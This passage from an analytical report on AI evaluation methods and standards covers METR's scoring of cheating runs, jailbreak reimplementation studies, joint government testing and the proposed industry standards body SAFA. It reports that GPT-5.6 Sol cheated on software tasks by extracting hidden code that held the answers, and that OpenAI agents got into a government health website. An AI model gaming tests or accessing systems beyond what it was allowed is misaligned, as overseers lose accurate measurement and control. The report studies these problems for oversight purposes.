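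ARC Prize uses its Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and its Provider Adapter harness to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The second kind is usually safer for testing dangerous abilities, because a model can look harmless if its harness makes it forget its plans. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage tests had this problem with OpenAI's models.

Comparing scores across harnesses causes confusion. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels.

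### Counting the runs in which a model cheated

Two groups can run the same model with the same settings and still report very different results because they treat some of the runs differently.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds on half its attempts (METR, 2026). A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to complete it. METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its success rate, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

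When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
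| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

At 40 hours a week, 11,400 hours is more than five years of work. The interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, and METR had few long tasks to begin with. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

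No rule for scoring runs in which a model cheats is clearly right. The model might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting the run as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the run out is fair only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve. The choice affects how Sol compares with Claude Mythos Preview, which had a time horizon of at least 16 hours in an earlier test.

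METR considered none of the three figures robust and relied partly on other benchmark scores to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It was still right to publish all three. If it had published only the first, readers would have seen a fairly ordinary result without knowing how much it depended on one rule.

Another group would also need to know how METR detected cheating and what it told the model, because METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat.

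### What happens when people repeat published work

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to reimplement 30 published jailbreak attacks and compared their success rates with those in the original papers. The new rates were on average only 0.26 percentage points higher, because high and low results cancelled out. Individual differences ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher, and the typical difference, ignoring direction, was 5.7 points.

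That is reasonably good agreement. If two groups each drew 100 requests at random and the true success rate was 50 per cent, their results would differ by 5.6 points on average by chance alone. The observed difference is much smaller than the differences between judges or numbers of attempts in the jailbreak studies described earlier, so most of these attacks seem to do roughly what their inventors claimed under the conditions they chose.

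The test was somewhat generous, however. For 22 of the attacks, the agents could consult the original code. The team also made a second attempt whenever a success rate came out more than 10 points too low, but not when it came out too high. Retrying only the low results helps to find mistakes, but it also raises the average and makes low results look rarer.

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that reads a study, runs its code, tries to replicate its results and tests whether they hold for other models or data. They tested it on 30 interpretability projects, and more than 90 per cent had at least one reproducibility failure, such as missing files or code that did not run. AI agents produced twenty of the projects and people only ten, so this is not the failure rate for the published literature.

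Human reviewers used the same checklists and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of them and 51 that the reviewers had missed. In one project, the report gave a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for a circuit. The original analysis had used only some of the examples, and the replication got a stronger correlation of 0.72. A reader of the report would not have known that the figure depended on which examples were included.

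Some of the 51 extra issues may be false alarms. The system ran three times and recorded a failure if any run produced one. If each run had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing a sound item, and the runs were independent, the item would be recorded as a failure about 14 per cent of the time. Reviewers rated the system's findings above 4.7 out of 5, but they also co-wrote the paper, and each project had only one reviewer.

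The evidence for running the code is stronger. Agreement with the human reviewers was above 80 per cent for the full system, but fell to an average of about 45 per cent when the system could only read the report or could not run the code. The human reviewers needed 2.2 hours per project, which helps to explain why ordinary peer reviewers seldom run the code.

### Governments sharing a test

The International Network has held several joint exercises to learn how countries can test models together. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial on a single model, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The second looked at whether models follow safety rules in different languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the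 third, in which institutes from eight countries and the European Commission tested AI agents.

One part of the third exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes translated 156 tasks and the agents' simulated tools from English into eight languages. Singapore ran all the main tests, and institutes then labelled the results as pass or fail. Two language models also judged them.

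In the main comparison, the translation, the people applying the labels, and how well the agents and judges understood each language all varied. It therefore did not test whether several countries would independently get the same result.

Translation caused problems because a task and its tools have to match. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail. On some harmless tasks, a technical failure counted as a failure to act safely, so a translation error could make an agent look more dangerous.

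Some annotators gave nearly every result a pass or fail, while others marked more results as impossible to assess. The published formula divides the number of passes by the total number of tasks, so unassessed results lower the pass rate. In an invented example, one annotator marks 60 results as passes, 80 as failures and 16 as impossible to assess, for a pass rate of 38 per cent. Another who splits those 16 evenly between pass and fail gets 44 per cent.

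A difference of that size could affect the conclusions. Across the two agents, the pass rate was about 40 per cent in English and averaged about 35 per cent across all languages. Each result came from a single run. Seah and colleagues rightly describe the figures as rough and say they were mainly trying to improve the method.

Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with human annotators on 15 to 36 per cent of results and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, but both were stricter in Mandarin. A correction based on English results would therefore make the Mandarin results worse.

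France tried another model and a different prompt for the judge, and South Korea varied the agents' settings. South Korea ran one agent five times at each of eleven temperatures and found no significant difference in safety. But Qualcomm's work on jailbreak judges showed that temperature matters in other tests, so a protocol should record it.

To separate these causes, a future exercise could have several institutes run the same English tasks on their own equipment and have bilingual annotators label a shared sample. Australia, Japan and South Korea did check Singapore's English labels. In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, three members ran the tests themselves, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

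Outsiders would have trouble repeating the fraud and leakage tests, because the report calls the models only A, B, C and D.

### Guidance, shared software and audits

Much of the advice on writing protocols is converging. NIST took comments on its draft guidance, AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026, and the Network built its July guide partly on that draft. Both cover automated benchmarks. The Network drew three principles from NIST's work: results should be comparable, the test should resemble real use, and the cost should be manageable. These principles can conflict, as they did with the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, so evaluators have to decide which matters most for their purpose.

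The Network also recommends shared software such as Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Moonshot, which Singapore used in the joint exercise. These programs send questions to models, handle errors and save logs in a consistent way. Sharing them saves work and avoids some mistakes in home-made code, although a fault in a popular program would affect everyone who uses it. Two groups using Inspect can still choose different prompts, judges and numbers of runs.

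Interpretability needs more than this because a group can repeat an experiment exactly and still disagree about what it means. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, June 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made their results impossible to compare.

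They propose three remedies:

- An online platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms of a study at any time after publication.
- Minimum guidelines based on what people learn there, such as testing a method on a random network and reporting the cases in which it fails.
- A record of the experiments, assumptions and earlier claims on which each claim depends.

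The record would be especially useful for safety decisions. If a company relied on a circuit to argue that its model was safe, and somebody later found a fault in the method used to identify it, readers could use the record to see which parts of the argument were affected. The platform may be harder to sustain because it depends on researchers spending time on other people's work. Lan and colleagues want people to test the system before trusting it, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

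Repeating a study on the same data also isn't enough to show that its explanation is right. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an explanation should make predictions that could prove wrong. It cites an SAE refusal feature that researchers found in chat data but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. Repeated audits of the chat data alone could all have confirmed the finding.

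### Public and private test items

If organisers publish their test items, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. Some agents can also find the answers online during a test. But if the items are private, outsiders can't check them for mistakes. A Microsoft team, for example, could find harmless requests in a set meant to test jailbreaks only because it could read the items.

There are several compromises:

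| Approach | Protection against training on the items | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | None | All items | Scores may reflect memory |
| Held-out test set | Good until items leak | A similar public set | Outsiders have to trust the organisers about the private items |
| Controlled access | Good if few people see the items | Approved reviewers can check all items | Somebody has to choose and pay the reviewers |
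| Regenerated items | Good for each new set | All retired items | New sets may be easier or harder |

A held-out set like MIB's works best when the organisers draw the public and private items in the same way. A higher score on the public items can then suggest that models have learned them, although those items might also be easier. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the leaderboard.

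Private items don't stay completely private if the model runs on its developer's servers, because the tester has to send them there. A contract can forbid keeping them, but outsiders can't easily verify that the developer complied.

With controlled access, an independent body can hold the test items and either run the test itself or let approved reviewers inspect them. NIST has started a programme in which it runs the tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme tests models on unseen data, beginning with models that handle both images and text. A public body has less reason than a company to favour particular developers, but an outsider should still check the items.

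Generating new test items is easiest when a program can write the questions and work out the answers, as in arithmetic. It is much harder for tests of harmful requests or deception, because people have to judge whether the new scenarios are as realistic as the old ones. Organisers can check that a new set is no easier than the last by running several older models on both.

For most safety benchmarks, it is probably best for the organisers to publish a representative sample, keep the current test items private, give an independent reviewer access to them, and release them once they are no longer in use. Mistakes would be found, though still late.

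### Models that nobody can test again

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it and repeat a test years later. A closed model is available only for as long as its developer, and sometimes a government, allows it. The Decoder reported that the US government was blocking Anthropic's Mythos 5 soon after its release. Once a model is unavailable, nobody can rerun a test to check an old score, and organisers can no longer use the model to compare two sets of test items.

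Some tests use a version of a model that ordinary users never had. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol partly without its usual restrictions and with access to its private reasoning. The Next Web reports that after the Astra launch OpenAI changed a published hacking score for Sol from 5.5 to 11.5 per cent, one of five figures it altered. The higher score reportedly came from a level of reasoning that customers can't buy.

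Special access also comes with conditions. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information. It also says the public should not treat the work as formal oversight.

Good logs are the best protection against losing access to a model. Another group can't use them to ask the model new questions, but it can rescore the recorded answers with a better judge or a different rule on cheating.

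Testers can also include an open-weight model in every test. If a later group gets the same score for that model, the group's setup probably works as the original did, so a different result for a newer closed model is less likely to come from the setup.

### A minimum protocol

The Network leaves open which of its recommendations a group with little money should follow first. Complete logs should probably be the priority, since a reader can use them to recover many of the other details. A test that rival groups are meant to accept should come with at least the following:

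- The exact model version, provider and date, with the reasoning effort, temperature and safeguards, and any special access that ordinary customers don't have.
- The harness as code that another group can run, including every prompt, tool and rule about memory. If the developer recommends a different harness, its score should appear separately.
- The judge's version and instructions, its error rates for each model and language, and the share of answers that the scoring software could not read.
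- The limits on attempts, reasoning, time and money, and what the test cost.
- The number of items and runs, with separate estimates of how much scores vary between runs and between items.
- A rule, written before the test, for technical failures, cheating and answers that nobody can assess. The report should give the number of each and show how the score changes under other reasonable rules.
- Complete logs of the model's and judge's work, either public or available to approved reviewers.
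- The score of at least one open-weight model that others can use to check their set-up.
- A dated list of every change to a published score, with the reason.
- The terms on which the developer gave access, including any right to approve the report.

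## Who can turn a test into a standard

No one has to follow a protocol just because it is complete. A test gains authority when researchers keep using it, an organisation adopts it or a law requires it, and different people are in control in each case.

| Route | Who writes the test | Who pays | Who can object | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use by researchers | Whoever publishes it | Universities and research funders | Anyone, by publishing a criticism | A low place on a leaderboard |
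| Consortium | Its members and staff | Members and donors | Mainly members | A poor grade, and perhaps lost customers |
| Government institute | Its staff, often with a contractor or partner | Taxpayers, sometimes with a partner | Whoever the institute consults | Nothing, unless another part of government acts |
| Formal standards body | A committee of interested groups | Mostly the groups that send experts | Committee members, and the public when a draft is open for comment | Nothing, unless a contract or law refers to the standard |
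| Industry authority | Its staff, under rules that companies agree | The companies | Members, and others if the rules allow | Whatever the members have agreed |
| Law | A regulator, or a body that it relies on | Taxpayers and the companies | The public in consultations, companies in court | Fines or a ban |

Researchers made AutoAttack the usual test for image classifiers without needing anyone's permission, and anybody could challenge a score by publishing a stronger attack. This is the most open route to a standard, but it puts little pressure on a company that keeps its weights secret, because the company loses almost nothing by staying off a leaderboard.

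A consortium can bring such companies into the work, as MLCommons has done, although its latest jailbreak benchmark still covers only open-weight models. The Appia Foundation plans to write open specifications that turn international standards into criteria an outside assessor can check, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. A single nonprofit can also publish a standard, but FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards will have an effect only if governments or other buyers use it.

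Some groups are setting rules for testers instead of writing tests. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test models, has published minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. AVERI, a nonprofit, promotes independent audits of AI companies but does not carry them out. Neither can make a company accept an audit. In October 2026, Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations envoy for digital technologies, called for certified auditors and for minimum testing standards like those in accounting (The Straits Times, *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*).

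Companies find it easier to agree on principles than on tests. On 4 December, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies attended the launch of King Charles III's Dumfries House Principles for AI. One principle is that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). That principle is not a test that can be run on a model and scored.

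### CAISSI and DualChem

The American government founded its AI Safety Institute inside NIST and has since renamed it twice, first to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and now to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, the first benchmark from the institute's partnership with Scale AI.

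DualChem has 600 chemistry questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. The answers could serve good or bad purposes, since the same process might make a useful material or a dangerous one. Experts assembled the questions, and evaluators with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale keeps the data private.

Scale ran about 30 leading models on the benchmark. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent. The models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question's risks were, and they usually answered even after identifying a question as dual-use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

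It isn't obvious what a good score would be, because a model that answers more questions correctly is more useful both to honest chemists and to would-be poisoners. Scale wants to know how much a novice gains from using a model, but to measure that directly, researchers would have to compare novices who have the model with novices who don't.

The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale supplied its experience in building tests. They work under a CRADA, a research agreement in which a federal agency may contribute staff and equipment but can't pay its partner, so Scale has to cover its own costs. Scale also builds tests for private companies, and Meta bought 49 per cent of it in 2025, so it matters that government staff can inspect the private questions themselves.

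Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. FedScoop mentions no pass mark, so a bad result probably has no automatic consequence. DualChem has official backing but is not yet a requirement.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that government institutes are well placed to help set standards because they have technical staff, a mandate to work with other countries and the ability to bring domestic groups together. People in the industry have questioned whether the American institute has enough staff and money, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

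### Committees that work by consensus

Formal standards bodies give outsiders the clearest right to object. At ISO and IEC, the main international bodies for technical standards, national organisations comment and vote on drafts. In the United States, the committee INCITS has begun work on the risks of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites companies, government, academics and civil society to take part.

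INCITS plans a framework for managing risk rather than a benchmark. The existing standard ISO/IEC 42001 likewise sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A company can meet such requirements without any of its models passing a particular test. The requirements can still help, for example by obliging a company to keep records that an outside tester needs.

European standards can have more legal effect. The European Commission has asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that support the EU's AI Act. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Companies can show compliance in other ways, but most would probably choose the standard because it is less risky.

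The main weakness of this route is that committees often need several years to agree on a standard, while defences against jailbreaks can improve greatly within months. A fixed set of attacks would soon be out of date. A committee could instead standardise the parts that change more slowly, such as how to report a judge's error rates, and leave a smaller group to update the attacks. Taking part also costs money, so a process open to everyone can still end up with more experts from large companies than from small ones.

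### When a law requires testing

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety and security requirements for frontier AI companies operating in the country. A new regulator would enforce them, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the proposed duties. Companies would have to:

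- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation;
- report incidents to the government rapidly;
- publish their safety and security frameworks;
- respond when the standards change.

The government promised "significant penalties" for breaking the rules, but it has not published a draft law, a start date or the thresholds that would determine which models the rules cover. The same day, it released 18 recommendations from a review of how OpenAI agents had got into an Australian government health website. It accepted all of them, including one to consider mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents.

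This is a large change from Australia's earlier voluntary standard, described in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Why we wrote the standard*. The department updated that standard in October 2025 with guidance on six practices.

A law can make testing compulsory, but someone still has to write a good test. A duty to "allow independent evaluation" doesn't settle which tests the evaluators should run, who chooses the evaluators, or who pays them. If the law gives those choices to the developer, the developer could comply by using a lenient evaluator and an easy benchmark.

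The American advocacy group ARI proposes that a federal regulator turn tests into standards, using industry practice, government analysis and independent research. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would bar standards from falling below a level already set, to stop companies from lobbying to weaken them. But the law would need to say that replacing a faulty benchmark doesn't count as lowering the standard, or the regulator might have to keep a test known to be faulty.

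### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning their own standards body. The idea goes back to 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, proposed an organisation modelled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under the oversight of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). At first, AI companies would voluntarily share new models with the organisation up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

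The AI standards body proposed by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, would create benchmarks for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). If it found major risks, it could also coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those who endorsed the proposal (Fortune, 2026).

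The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were discussing such a body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed three days later that it was working on the idea with the other two. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch the body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The companies provisionally call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

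Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted a body with federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that this plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李佳, summarizing The Information's report in Chinese in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia. 李佳 adds that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

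According to 李佳, SAFA would have these tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release;
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- turning the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices;
- setting qualifications for independent auditors;
- deciding, with standards and benchmarks, which models need evaluation.

The working group has not decided whether SAFA would test models itself, how it would divide the work with CAISSI, or who could join. Meta and many open-weight developers would probably be outside the first round of evaluations, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Stan notes that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

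SAFA does not appear to have opened by 4 December 2026. A news aggregator announced its launch in October, but no established outlet seems to have confirmed this.

If SAFA opens in its planned form, it will lack much of what gives FINRA its authority. American stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and the SEC supervises it. A company could presumably refuse to join SAFA, or leave after a bad result.

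Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. They agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They may therefore choose their auditors before SAFA has decided what qualifications an auditor needs.

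### The case for an industry body

The companies know the most about how their models work and have the computers and staff to test them. Hassabis wrote that funding would have to be substantial and would probably come mostly from industry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Few outside groups could afford tests as expensive as ARC Prize's.

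A body created by the companies could also require them to show testers their models' private reasoning. It could change a test within weeks of a new attack, without waiting for a law or a committee.

The argument from speed is fairly convincing. Even if SAFA misses its target by a year, it could be ahead of most formal standards. The arguments from expertise and access are weaker, because companies can share both without controlling the test. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI let METR see private reasoning in June. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said people at the frontier agree that "third parties should test out AI systems", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He wants the results to feed into standards and policy.

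### Whether the test would be accurate

Companies that write their own test might choose questions their models already handle well, or set the pass mark just below their current scores. They could do this without meaning to, and the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 had unintended biases. A test written by three companies should cover more faults than a test written by one, but could still miss faults common only in other developers' models.

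Whoever runs SAFA can answer this objection with better evidence. If SAFA published its protocol, logs and the judge's error rates, outside groups could look for mistakes and try other harnesses. SAFA could also pay independent researchers to write some of the items and require evidence of validity before adopting a benchmark. People with no stake in the companies should set the pass marks.

In August 2026 a team led by Andrew Trask of OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on privacy technology, described a "double blind" evaluation designed to hide the test prompts from the company that runs the model and the model's weights from the tester. The team tried it on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from Google. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the set-up still requires some trust. The method would allow an outside group to keep its questions private,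 so secrecy isn't a good reason for companies to control the questions.

Auditors also have a conflict of interest, because hoping for another contract gives them a reason to be lenient. To reduce this risk, the companies could pay into a common fund and let somebody else assign the auditors. SAFA's own advisers could have conflicts too. Candidates for scientific adviser reportedly include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both have relevant expertise, but Barnes shouldn't help decide whether METR qualifies as an auditor, and Christiano shouldn't rule on OpenAI's models.

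### Who would have power over it

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He says that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them, who takes part and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with these companies, so both sides have an interest in the outcome.

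A more accurate test would not answer Gomez's objection. Suppose a perfectly valid evaluation costs $500,000 per model. Google could easily afford it, but a small developer might have to give up. Similarly, a rule requiring developers to monitor every user is practical for a company that runs its model on its own servers, but not for one that lets people download the weights.

Leaving Meta and most open-weight developers out of the first evaluations would spare them some costs, but they could later be subject to SAFA rules they had no part in writing. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, may not want a seat, since he rejects industry-wide coordination and says each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Other developers should at least be able to choose whether to take one.

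Formal standards bodies use several safeguards against this kind of exclusion. SAFA could give votes to smaller developers, open-weight developers and public-interest groups, publish drafts, and answer objections in writing. It could base its thresholds on what a model can do instead of who made it, and charge fees in proportion to revenue. An appeals panel that the founding companies don't control would also help.

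Competition law is a related concern. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain safety conversations between rivals. The best-known criticism came on 15 September from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was not talking about SAFA, whose name and plans were first reported nine days later. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* says he was giving his personal opinion. It also reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the three companies needed no waiver to talk about safety.

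*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Unlike an agreement to slow down, an agreement on how to measure jailbreaks need not restrict what competitors produce.

Still, agreeing on a test can create antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* lists technical standards with release timing and model capabilities as subjects that can raise competition concerns, because standards can affect how companies design products. It recommends that companies define the joint work narrowly, limit what commercial information they exchange, keep making their own decisions and check whether the arrangement excludes rivals.

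In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one competition expert suggests that a standards organisation could work within existing law. Another warns that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several prefer guidance to an antitrust exemption. One form of guidance is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. SAFA's founders could ask for a letter before they start, but the letter would not stop private lawsuits, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says that existing legal protections for joint research are only partial.

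One of those protections, part of American law since 2004, limits the damages that a standards organisation can face if it notifies the authorities and its procedures include openness, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. It covers the organisation but not the companies taking part. Opening SAFA to rivals would therefore help to answer Gomez and reduce SAFA's own legal risk.

The hardest choice is what should happen when a model fails a test. If SAFA only publishes the result and each company decides for itself whether to release its model, the risk to competition is fairly small, but a company can ignore the test. If SAFA can block a release, companies can't ignore the test, but three companies might be able to keep a competitor's product off the market. Hassabis's original proposal was closer to the second arrangement because it included the power to coordinate a slowdown. It would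 be better for SAFA to help develop and run tests while a public regulator decides which ones to require, sets the penalties and hears appeals. FINRA works under this kind of public supervision, and Australia's proposed regulator could provide it in Australia. In the United States, the companies would need the government involvement that they failed to get in September.

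## Adopting a test before it is validated

Whoever sets the first official standards for frontier AI will probably be in a hurry, and the quickest option is to adopt an existing test. That test can then become hard to replace, even if nobody has shown that it measures what its name suggests.

1. The test is convenient. Anyone can download its items and software, and it produces a single number.
2. People cite it. Researchers report the score so that readers can compare it with earlier ones, companies put it in their announcements, and policies start to refer to it.
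3. Developers optimise for it. Even if they never train on the items, they keep the techniques that raise the score. Bean and colleagues point out that this gradually fits new methods to one particular test.
4. Replacing it becomes costly. Nobody can compare scores on a new test with the old ones, some of the old models are no longer available to retest, and companies with good scores have a reason to defend the test.

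Nobody has to act in bad faith for this to happen.

### How often validity evidence is missing

*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, describes one danger of relying on unvalidated safety tests. The researchers calculated a general ability score for many language models from ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely it correlated with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. More capable models tended to score higher on many of these benchmarks. A developer could therefore improve a model's general ability and present the higher safety score as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

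A safety test can be valid even if its scores correlate with general ability. For example, a model needs some knowledge to avoid repeating falsehoods. But a developer who claims credit for safety work should show an improvement beyond what the model's general ability would predict.

Greater ability can also make a model less safe. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) note in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 couldn't help anyone design a weapon.

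Since 2024, two large reviews have examined how people design and justify benchmarks. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining papers and kept 445 benchmarks. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks.

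| Review | Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Define what they measure | 78.2% |
| | Present any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| | Use statistical tests or report uncertainty when comparing results | 16.0% |
| | Use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Yu and colleagues | Test only for risks that their developers had defined in advance | 81% |
| | Rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates | 79% |
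| | Test only single exchanges with a model | 68% |
| | Base definitions or measures on an established framework or outside rules | 38% |
| | Distinguish between levels of harm | 17% |

The 53.4 per cent figure is generous, because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. But a benchmark can be valid even if nobody has published the evidence. The percentages are approximate, because when two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most widely used.

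One common weakness is choosing items because they are easy to get. About one benchmark in eight relied entirely on such items. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

Yu and colleagues object to pass-or-fail rates mainly because they don't measure how often a problem would arise in real use or how much harm it would do. In an invented example, half of a benchmark's prompts are of a common kind and half are of a rare kind. Model A fails on 1 per cent of the common prompts and 11 per cent of the rare ones, and model B does the reverse, so both fail on 6 per cent of the benchmark. If 99 per cent of real harmful requests are of the common kind and the rest are of the rare kind, model A will fail on 1.1 per cent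 of all real harmful requests and model B on 10.9 per cent.

Some of their other criticisms are less serious. A benchmark for known jailbreaks doesn't have to discover unforeseen risks, as long as nobody treats it as a general safety test. They largely praise AIR 2024, and regulators might find it attractive because its risk categories come from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. But it has gaps that matter for official use: it reports refusal rates without margins of error and tests only single exchanges.

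### SWE-bench

SWE-bench tests programming rather than safety, but its rise and fall are unusually well documented. Researchers built it in 2023 from faults reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and the fault report and has to write a fix. Hidden tests then check that the fault is gone and that the fix hasn't broken anything else. Most of these tests came from the programmers who fixed the original faults.

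By August 2024, SWE-bench was one of the most popular software engineering tests for AI models. OpenAI was using it under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities, to help assess how far its models could act on their own. However, many of the tasks were unfair. In one, a hidden test required a warning message with exact wording that the model had no way of knowing.

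OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers checked 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious fault. This removed 68.3 per cent of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 16 per cent on the original benchmark and 33.2 per cent on the new one. The new set had easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original had probably understated the model's ability.

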